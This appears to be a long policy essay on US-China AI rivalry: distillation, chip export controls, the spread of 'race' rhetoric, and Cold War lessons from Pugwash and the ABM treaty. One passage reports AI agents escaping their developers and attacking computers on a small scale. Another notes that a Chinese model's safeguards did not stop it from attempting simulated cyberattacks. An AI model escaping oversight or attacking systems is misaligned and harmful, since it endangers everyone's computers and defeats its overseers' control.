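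The two countries also dispute how China got its models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which costs far less than developing it from scratch. The House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. Graylin replies that most or all laboratories practise distillation and that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six companies, while some analysts credited part of China's progress to greater efficiency. Graylin's reply is a good answer to the claim that China only copies, but it doesn't address the charge of fraud. Companies that go to such trouble to copy the best models evidently want to be near the frontier.

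The claim about different goals is therefore right about what the Chinese government emphasizes, but wrong if it means that China is not competing with the United States to develop the most advanced AI.

### Three kinds of stake

Two countries with the same goal are in a zero-sum contest only if one reaching it prevents the other from doing so. This is true of only some of the things the United States and China stand to gain or lose from AI.

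| Kind of stake | If China gets more of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalrous | The United States has less | An advanced chip that only one of them can buy |
| Shared gain | The United States has as much as before, or more | A medicine that patients in both countries can take |
| Shared danger | Both are worse off | A model that helps criminals anywhere break into banks |

More of the best chips for one country means fewer for the other, because the factories that make them can't meet demand. The American rule of January 2026 that allowed H200 sales to China required exporters to certify that the United States had enough of the chips and that making more for China would not take factory capacity away from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The shortage, and with it this part of the competition, could ease as companies build more factories.

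Military advantage is rivalrous by definition. Market share is too, because shares add to 100 per cent, but sales need not be, because the market can grow. Suppose American companies have 90 per cent of a market worth $100 billion. If the market grows to $300 billion and their share drops to 70 per cent, their sales rise from $90 billion to $210 billion, though an American official who looks only at market share will call this a defeat.

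Research mostly benefits both countries. Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their major models, and American competitors can use the methods without paying for the experiments. If a Chinese hospital's AI learned to find cancers earlier, American doctors could eventually use the technique. Patients in both countries could benefit, even though the companies would still compete over patents and prices.

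Misuse by third parties is already a shared danger. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on tests in July 2026, found that Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, was much weaker than the leading American models at attacking computers. But its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and in one of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

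Chinese officials worry about American models for the same reason. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that could make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in software. He was partly worried about protecting the Communist Party's rule, which Washington has no wish to do, but Chinese and American banks both need protection from thieves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while security partners tested it, so the company seems to have accepted some responsibility for the danger. Two weeks is short, though, and Z.ai can't recall the weights once they are public.

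An accident could be dangerous even if it did little direct damage. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, imagines a malfunction that the other country mistakes for a coordinated attack, with AI systems acting so fast that officials have little time to learn what happened. Xiao wants the two governments to rehearse such cases. Losing control of an AI system is another such danger. If a system escaped from its developers and began attacking computers, as OpenAI's agents did on a small scale in July 2026, there would be no reason to expect it to attack only one country's computers.

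A single product can fall under all three headings. A model that is good at finding software flaws attracts customers for its maker, helps programmers everywhere fix those flaws, and helps criminals exploit them.

### The hardest case: chip export controls

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has sometimes loosened the limits. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The government would take a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At the end of May it clarified that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it operates (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

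That left a large gap, because a Chinese company could still rent American chips in someone else's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. About 760 H200s would reach that limit, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

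Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. American officials suspect traders in these countries of passing chips on to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation on suspicion of doing this.

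The best evidence that the controls slow China is Chinese companies' efforts to get around them. The Megaspeed case is one example. In another, American prosecutors allege that a Thai company helped send Nvidia chips to Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. Companies would not run such legal risks, or pay to rent chips abroad, if they could buy equally good ones at home. The Huxiu article on the December rankings also listed limits on hardware and distillation among the causes of China's fall.

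The rankings are weaker evidence. The gap on the index had begun to widen before the November rule could have had much effect, and American companies had just released several strong models. The narrowing that Graylin describes, from 12 to 14 months down to two or three, does not prove that the controls failed either. Graylin starts from a different estimate of the gap than CAISI does, and China might have caught up completely without the controls, which no one can test.

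The controls have also pushed China to replace American chips. DeepSeek and Z.ai are adapting their models to run on Chinese chips, with the government's encouragement. Graylin puts China's chips and chipmaking equipment one or two generations behind the best in the West and expects the controls to speed their progress. China had wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause. But they gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided, and those sales help pay for better ones.

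Both effects can be real, and whether the controls make sense depends largely on timing. Suppose that they hold Chinese AI back by a year until 2031, but also lead China to make chips as good as American ones in 2035 instead of 2038. An American official who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2031 should favour the controls. An official who expects them in 2036 has reason to worry, because China would by then no longer need American chips. Without the controls, China would still need them in 2036, and Washington could withhold them. These dates are invented, and officials have no reliable ones.

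The US Commerce Department says the November rule prevents companies from getting round existing restrictions. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's view that the rule abuses the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech industries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

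Each side has a point, because the same chips can train a model to plan missile strikes or to design medicines. Morrison Foerster's lawyers, who have no obvious reason to take Beijing's side, say the controls aim to limit Chinese access to computing power for both military and civilian AI. Data centres thus create the same security dilemma that Jervis described with the British navy. The rule's title makes matters worse by referring to "American super intelligence technology", since a Chinese planner could easily conclude that Washington means to build superintelligence and keep it for itself.

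The two countries switched positions in October 2025, when China extended its export controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. Beijing said it was protecting national security, and American officials called the controls economic coercion.

### Where the zero-sum objection applies

A simple way to test the objection is to ask whether the United States would be worse off if China had more and the United States had the same as before. The United States would be worse off if the Chinese army got better software for finding targets. American officials are right to see a contest over such software, although the two countries could still share an interest in avoiding a war. For now, officials are also right to see a contest over the scarcest chips.

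If Chinese factories used AI to make cheaper solar panels, some American manufacturers would lose sales and many American customers would save money. The objection applies only in part here, because counting just the lost sales leaves out the savings. If Chinese companies became better at testing whether their models could help a criminal attack a bank, the United States would gain. The language of dominance is mistaken in that field, because the United States is better off with a rival that tests its models well.

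Export controls can't make these distinctions precisely. A licensing officer can count the chips in a data centre and find out who owns it, but can't tell whether next year's customer will use them for a weapon, a medicine or a safety test. The controls may still be justified despite the objection, but they also prevent shared gains, and a government that sees the whole contest as zero-sum will wrongly count the loss of those gains as part of its success.

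## How the race framing spread and what it does to policy

Researchers warned about the language of an AI race before most American politicians adopted it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, feared that such talk would encourage "corner-cutting on safety and governance" and make conflict more likely. But they thought the talk had some basis, because research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and China had just announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

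### From a warning to a national plan

Soon after China's 2017 plan set this goal for 2030, the defence consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 investigation by Transformer, cites the article and follows the idea of an AI race from there to the White House.

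Technology companies soon began using the race framing too. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data. He said that if the United States restricted work on things like facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Dario Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that a pause in American development would hand AI's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, found nationalist language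 about AI among both senators and company representatives.

In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its coming AI plan. In its reply, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and mentioned China more than 30 times. It cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, buy more AI for the government and relax copyright limits on training data. Google asked for federal rules that would override state laws on the most advanced models.

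The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* that July. It contained more than 90 policy actions, including removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and speeding up military purchases. The plan said the United States had to win "just like we won the space race". In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott replied that the space race had also led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

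Companies had spent years using the race to argue for lighter rules, but by September 2026 they had partly changed their position. When Amodei called for slower progress, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Donald Trump used the race argument to refuse their request, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

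### Who promoted the framing, and why

Much of the evidence in the Transformer investigation is public. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran similar television advertisements, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million.

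These facts show who promoted the framing and what they stood to gain, but not that the promoters changed any official's mind. Transformer says only that they "appear" to have shaped policy, and it accepts that some of them sincerely fear China. Its most direct evidence about motive is a report in The New Yorker that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "a sales pitch", but that is the official's opinion, not an admission by Altman. Money is ambiguous evidence too. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays on the race, and it reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if other people believe him, but someone who sincerely expected such a race would have invested in the same way.

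Philip Green complained that nuclear strategists used the authority of science to support policies they already favoured. AI companies have a similar advantage, because officials can't easily check what a laboratory tells them about models it hasn't released. The companies also have more money at stake than most of the strategists did. Their claims can still be true, however. OpenAI had a lot to gain from saying that China meant to overtake the United States by 2030, but China's 2017 plan largely supports that claim.

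The critics have interests as well. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy, also supported think tanks that its article connects with the Biden administration's chip controls. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who gave the early warning about race talk, co-wrote the paper that the investigation draws on. Several other critiques cite him, so treating them all as separate confirmations would count some of his work more than once.

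When Amodei asked for a slowdown, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused him of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. Sacks added that AI companies could be liable for enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so their wish to slow down was not purely altruistic. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes the exchange. Sacks may be right about the companies' motives, but those motives don't affect whether the models are dangerous, just as what China intends doesn't depend on OpenAI's commercial interests.

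### What winning means

American officials and companies agree that the United States should win, but they have meant different things by it.

| What winning means | Who has meant this | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Being first to an AI that brings lasting dominance | Senior Biden officials, Aschenbrenner | Keep advanced chips from China |
| Having the world use American chips and models | Sacks, Nvidia | Sell American technology widely |
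| Putting AI into the armed forces fastest | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Wang | Approve and buy military AI quickly |

Arbel and Tokson objected in the online magazine Lawfare that AI has no finish line. Their objection counts mainly against the first meaning. Sacks could reply that a market has no finish line either, yet companies still gain or lose customers every year.

Arbel and Tokson's other main objection applies to all three meanings. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but think people who talk of a race treat this limited benefit as if it overrode everything else. Governments routinely weigh innovation against safety when they regulate medicines, cars and power plants. Hegseth told the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system doesn't do what people want. A regulator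 would also compare the two risks, but Hegseth settled the comparison in advance for every system.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and the government takes 30 days to test each new model before release. If the companies keep working on their next models during the tests, the lead shrinks by about one month in total, rather than one month per model. Someone who thinks the lead must never shrink will reject the tests, while someone who weighs the benefits of testing against the delay will ask what the testers might find and whether a six-month lead is much worse than a seven-month one. The lead might not shrink at all, because Chinese companies that learn from American models would also have to wait for them. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports a similar argument, that China's progress depends closely on the pace of progress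 in the United States.

Abiri accepted the race for the sake of argument and asked whether dropping safety rules would help to win it. He thinks it would help only if leads last, rules slow companies down a lot, and a faster country is a safer one. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cited a gap between American and Chinese models that had shrunk from 9 per cent to 2 in thirteen months, but the gap had widened again by December 2026. His objection to the third is stronger, because a country that releases a dangerous model first may be the first to suffer from it.

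### Critics outside the United States

Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises an anthology of essays that the University of Cambridge published in June 2026. Its director, Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, thinks that countries will inevitably compete over AI, but that calling this an arms race encourages nationalism and leaves less room for countries such as Britain. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real threats do. The US Air Force's part in the missile gap is an example. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, thinks the wish to win distracts governments from building the institutions and safeguards that would make AI useful.

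Some of these contributors come from countries that a two-power race would push aside, which gives them a reason to dislike the idea. But in his essay, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro uses Japan's experience to warn that states lose influence when they become complacent about new technology. A government could take this as a reason to compete harder.

Xiao, the researcher at Tsinghua University, makes three objections. First, AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open software that cross borders, so talk of a zero-sum contest ignores how people develop it. Second, a government that wants to win puts speed ahead of safety and becomes reluctant to share information about risks. Third, zero-sum thinking leads each side to see the other's precautions as attacks, and makes any politician who proposes cooperation look as though he is giving something away.

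Her first objection is weaker than the other two, because countries that depend on each other can use the dependence as a weapon, as the United States and China have both done with chips and rare earths. The third is hard to dismiss because there is already an example in American politics. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

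### The case for the framing

Defenders of the race framing mainly argue that it is accurate. Sacks estimates in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) that the American lead is six to nine months, and says that too much regulation could lose it. Babin (2026), a Republican congressman, defends the race in *Trump sees the China threat*, arguing that American leadership isn't guaranteed and depends on good policy, not government control. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wants some safety measures but says that losing the edge over China would threaten national security. Ferguson, who has no obvious wish to encourage the race, also treats it as real. The evidence on chips, models and military planning partly supports them. China wants many of the same things as the United States, and only one country can have some of them.

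They can also defend the framing as useful. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer. She meant this as a criticism, but a supporter of new power lines or chip factories might see it as a reason to use the framing. Werner (2024) argues against the framing in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, but she also thinks that presenting AI as a contest with China is "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning support from both parties, and that the same rhetoric made spending on climate policy possible.

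This is a serious argument, since a country that can't agree on anything else may need a rival to get useful things built. But supporters can't stop others from using the rivalry to justify bad causes. Someone who has persuaded Congress to pay for a chip factory by citing competition with China has also made it easier for a company to use that competition as a reason to resist a safety test.

### Decisions made in the name of the race

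On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. The White House said Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". DeepSeek released its powerful R1 model the same day, so the model can hardly have prompted the decision, though Sacks later argued that it had proved Trump right. Trump might well have revoked the order even if China had had no AI companies, because he and his party generally favour lighter regulation.

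In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it. AI companies also had a commercial reason to want the ban, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. Despite the warning, Congress did not enact the ban.

The same framing has supported opposite policies on chip sales. Biden's officials restricted sales to keep China from winning. Trump's officials have allowed some sales, and Phenomenal World (2025) describes their new priority as exporting American AI technology around the world. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Because the framing fits both policies, it can't by itself explain either.

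The framing does not always prevail over safety either. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. This was a drastic shift, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). But in the same month, the government banned two of Anthropic's best models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against cyberattacks. It would not have held back one of its own leading companies if it believed speed mattered more than anything.

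The race seems to be less a cause of American policy than an argument people use for policies they want for several reasons. It probably makes some of those policies easier to pass. Measuring how much easier would require knowing how the same officials would have acted without it.

### Does the framing fulfil itself?

Many critics say that the framing could create the race it describes. In Werner's account, American companies and officials say that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have to catch up or stop the United States from getting there. They speed up, Americans take this as proof that they were right, and the cycle starts again. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", one that comes true because people act on it. The race belief could come true this way if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each would prefer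 restraint but doubts that the other will show it.

Some of the same critics also argue that China is not racing, which fits awkwardly with the claim that the race framing fulfils itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the story of a race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in important respects still was one. He thought the real race to human-level AI was among mostly American companies. China's "AI Plus" plan of that year did not mention human-level AI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its five-year plan of March 2026 promised only to "explore development paths" towards general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The evidence that China isn't racing for superintelligence is also evidence that American talk of a race, which had gone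 on for eight years by 2025, has not so far made it do so. The framing may still fulfil itself later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes that view and advises the United States not to provoke a race that China does not yet seem determined to run.

It is also hard to say who started the cycle. China's 2017 plan came before most of the American alarm and helped cause it. In October 2018 Xi Jinping was already telling the Politburo to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies.

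Several Chinese texts respond to the United States more directly, though most address its actions rather than its framing of the contest. At the United Nations in July 2023, nine months after the first broad chip controls, the ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others' progress. After the controls, China restricted exports of two metals used in chips, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this exchange of measures a "snowball effect". The metal restrictions look like retaliation, but the fund is less clearly a response to the controls because it was the third of its kind in a decade.

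China's rules for generative AI are a similar case. In July 2023 regulators dropped a plan to license all such services in advance, and Abiri reports that some scholars attribute this partly to a wish to help Chinese companies compete. But the regulators kept strict controls on content, and any government that wanted economic growth might also have dropped the licensing plan. Abiri admits that outsiders cannot see how Beijing reached the decision.

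The most direct evidence about the effect of the wording comes from a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its plan. Samm Sacks, who was there, told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, reported secondhand, but it describes a plausible kind of harm. Even if the wording did not make China build anything faster, it could have weakened the Chinese officials and scientists who wanted to be careful.

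Chip sales come closest to showing the effect of American rhetoric apart from the effect of American actions. Washington relaxed its limits on the H200 but kept talking about a race, and China still held back from buying. Perhaps Beijing took the talk seriously, or perhaps it mainly wanted to protect China's own chipmakers. Both explanations fit what happened. Only records of the Chinese government's discussions could show how much each mattered, and historians had to wait decades for the equivalent Soviet records.

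The race framing has not prevented every agreement between the US and China. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In November he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

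Ending the race talk wouldn't necessarily reassure China, either. During the American debate over slowing AI in September 2026, Chinese experts quoted by the state newspaper Global Times said both sides were trying to contain China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) repeated their comments. It was published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet with its own reasons for spreading this view, and two state outlets don't speak for every Chinese official. But if the view is common in Beijing, an American leader who stopped calling AI a race would still have to convince people there that he meant it.

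## What the Pugwash conferences did

In the mid-1950s, scientists had almost no chance to meet and persuade people on the other side of the Cold War. The Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, brought American and Soviet scientists together to talk about nuclear weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project on moral grounds, helped organize the first meeting in 1957. He recalled in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that he and his colleagues thought it would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants voted unanimously to continue. Rotblat and the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

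The prize shows that people thought highly of the conferences, but not whether the scientists who attended changed any government's policy. The best evidence that they did concerns missile defence.

### How the conferences worked

A committee of five, from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, decided whom to invite, often on a colleague's recommendation. About 70 per cent of the people at the first meeting were physicists, and many knew one another's research. Participants came as individuals and, in Rotblat's words, represented "nobody but ourselves". The organizers kept journalists out. According to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020), participants read one another's papers in advance and talked for three to five days on the understanding that nobody would later reveal who had said what. The committee also set aside small rooms for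 private conversations and arranged banquets, picnics and walks on beaches.

The organizers disagreed about what kind of meeting would do the most good. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had tried to stop the bombing of Japanese cities, wanted small groups to tackle immediate political problems and try to influence governments. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wanted somewhat larger meetings where scientists could clarify their own thinking. The committee decided to hold both. As attendance grew, from 22 in 1957 to 175 in London in 1962, participants did more of the detailed work in small working groups. American and Soviet scientists who had met at the conferences also set up a disarmament study group of their own, without other countries.

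Diplomats now call talks between officials Track 1, talks between outsiders Track 2, and talks that include both Track 1.5. Pugwash began as Track 2 but moved towards Track 1.5 in the early 1960s, when Western governments saw that it could be useful and began sending their own advisers. These advisers included Henry Kissinger; Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser; and Solly Zuckerman, the British defence adviser who had criticized the nuclear strategists.

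### Persuading the people whom leaders trusted

According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (2018), the founders aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in touch and educate the public. They held some public meetings, including one in Vienna in 1958 that drew nearly 10,000 people, but they mostly relied on private persuasion. If a scientist convinced a foreign colleague who was trusted by leaders at home, that colleague could take the argument to them.

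American and British scientists could criticize their governments openly, but many were outsiders whom officials distrusted. Soviet participants had much less freedom to speak but belonged to an elite with direct links to the Kremlin. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista called this the "paradox of state strength". An American with a good argument might therefore have more influence in Moscow, through one well-placed physicist, than in Washington.

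Many of the Americans at Pugwash accepted deterrence and wanted to make it safer, whereas Anatol Rapoport wanted governments to stop thinking strategically. By the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took deterrence as their starting point, while Japanese scientists still wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. Evangelista adds that the Soviet participants accepted deterrence only after the Americans persuaded them. The Americans' position was close to Oskar Morgenstern's view that each superpower was safer if the other could retaliate.

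Their method, though, was close to what Rapoport called a debate. They tried to show Soviet colleagues that a limit on weapons would be good for the Soviet Union, instead of threatening or outwitting them. The closed sessions also helped address Marshall Wood's objection to Rapoport that a national leader has to answer to critics at home for every concession. A physicist could admit in private that he had been wrong without conceding anything on his country's behalf.

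### Why a shield might be dangerous

An anti-ballistic missile destroys an incoming missile before it reaches its target. Soviet officials at first saw no threat in such a weapon, since it could harm only an attacker. In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that defensive systems did not cause the arms race, because their purpose was to save lives. Soviet officials also found American objections to missile defense hard to appreciate because their commanders planned to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, and so had given less thought to preserving each side's ability to retaliate.

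Donald Brennan, the American strategist who had reviewed Rapoport's *Strategy and Conscience*, shared this Soviet view. He argued in 1969 that his government should care more about saving Americans than about being able to kill Russians.

American scientists made two arguments against missile defence. One was that it would lead the other side to build more missiles. Suppose the United States wants 400 warheads to reach their targets after a Soviet attack, the number that Robert McNamara thought sufficient. If the Soviet Union has no defences, 400 surviving warheads are enough. But if it builds a system that might stop between 20 and 80 per cent of them, a cautious American planner will assume 80 per cent and make sure that 2,000 warheads survive. If the system stops only 20 per cent, 1,600 will get through, four times as many as if the Soviet Union had built no defences.

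The other argument was that defences would make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a system that can stop 300. The system is not much use against a full attack, since 700 would still get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 700 of the other's warheads, the attacker's system can stop all 300 that remain. Each side then has a reason to attack first and a reason to fear that the other will. Without the defences, the attacker would face 300 warheads in reply, which would probably deter anyone.

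In both examples, each government may want only to protect its people, so both are clear cases of the security dilemma. But the arguments depend on facts about the weapons. The first rests on the assumption that an extra warhead costs less than the defences needed to stop it. American scientists were confident of this because an attacker could add cheap decoys. If defences had been cheap and reliable, or if both sides had first agreed to keep only a few missiles, Brennan's position would have been much stronger.

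### From the conferences to the treaty

American physicists presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. He met American scientists again at smaller gatherings that year, and two Americans who knew him before and after thought these talks had made him more sympathetic to their argument. Accounts of his views differ somewhat, but this is the most specific evidence that the meetings changed an important Soviet scientist's mind. He could have read the same case in American journals, but the articles there were about American interests. At the meetings, he could raise Soviet objections and hear the answers.

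von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, names two senior Soviet scientists who then helped to bring their government round. One was Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet programme on nuclear fusion, and the other was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who led the Soviet Pugwash group. Soviet scientists later said much the same themselves. In a letter described in Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms control advisers*, they recalled that Americans had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be both futile and counterproductive. But they wrote it in the 1980s, when they wanted American colleagues to join them in opposing a new American defence programme, so they had a reason to emphasize past cooperation.

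In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the fullest study of the subject, Evangelista found several ways the argument could have reached Soviet leaders. Some of the scientists, or their superiors at the Academy, knew the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin and members of the commission that dealt with arms control. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the dispute attracted the leaders' attention. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the American-Soviet study group. One regular Soviet participant also worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service, and could have reported what he heard.

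The American government was making the same case officially. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the United States first made it to Soviet leaders in June 1967, when President Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin went red in the face and said that defence was moral and offence immoral. A year later the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on both defensive and offensive weapons. The talks began in November 1969, and the two sides took a year and a half to agree to aim for a permanent treaty on missile defence, as the Soviet negotiator Nazarkin (2021) recounts.

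Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. The treaty allowed each country to defend only two places, its capital and one missile field, which left most of its territory open to attack. Two years later they reduced the limit to one place each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Did the scientists make the difference?

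The Soviet government eventually adopted the position that American scientists had been urging since 1964. Evangelista thinks an important reason was that the Americans had convinced Soviet scientists. But Soviet leaders also had other reasons to sign.

Missile defence was expensive and did not work well. The Soviet Union had built only about half the launchers it planned around Moscow, and its engineers had good reason to doubt that the system could stop a large attack. If Brezhnev's technical advisers had all reached this conclusion, he would lose little by giving up missile defence, whether or not he thought it dangerous. Soviet leaders also wanted some kind of agreement to improve relations with Washington.

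Supporters of the American defence programme argued instead that Moscow negotiated because it feared superior American technology. The timing gives them some support. On 24 June 1968 the Senate rejected an attempt to delay the American system, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits. But a government is unlikely to reverse its policy in three days, so Soviet leaders had probably been considering the change before the vote. They may still have been worried about the American programme, which Congress had been debating for months.

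Official talks could also have persuaded Soviet leaders without the scientists' help. If no Soviet physicist had attended Pugwash, Kosygin would still have heard the case against missile defence at Glassboro, and Soviet negotiators would have heard it repeatedly after 1969. From then on, Soviet officials used the language of strategic stability in public and in private. They may have believed it, or they may have used it because they knew the Americans wanted to hear it.

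Whether the scientists were necessary depends largely on what Soviet experts thought of their own technology. If they were all pessimistic, the leaders would probably have signed without any advice about stability. If some still expected a better system to work, the leaders needed a reason to give it up, and the scientists had supplied one. The available records do not show which was true. Even in the second case, American officials might have persuaded Moscow without the scientists. So if both cases are equally likely, the chance that the scientists were necessary is somewhat below one-half, which is still a lot of influence for a few dozen people with a small budget.

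The treaty's effect is harder to judge. It was part of the superpowers' first bilateral arms control agreement, and it made later ones easier. But neither government had been about to build a nationwide missile defence, and the treaty did not slow the build-up of missiles and warheads, as the American scientists had hoped it would. American officials had justified putting several warheads on each missile partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. This supports the scientists' claim that defences encourage the other side to build more, but the United States kept adding warheads after the treaty limited those defences.

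### The test ban and a message to Hanoi

The evidence is weaker for the 1963 test ban. In 1972 Millionshchikov credited Pugwash with a part in the test ban and several other agreements, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the ban on biological weapons. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, found independent evidence only for the missile defence treaty, although she belongs to the Canadian Pugwash group and might have been expected to claim more. She gives much of the credit for the test ban to public marches against the bomb. APS (1996), a newsletter for American physicists, gives Pugwash more credit, saying that the scientists' dialogue made the first attempts to slow the arms race credible.

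At the London conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed a solution to the main technical problem. They suggested placing sealed, automatic instruments in each country to detect underground tests, so that foreign inspectors could visit less often. The Soviet government took up the idea that December and also offered two or three inspections a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven. The two governments finally left underground tests out of the treaty, so they did not need the instruments.

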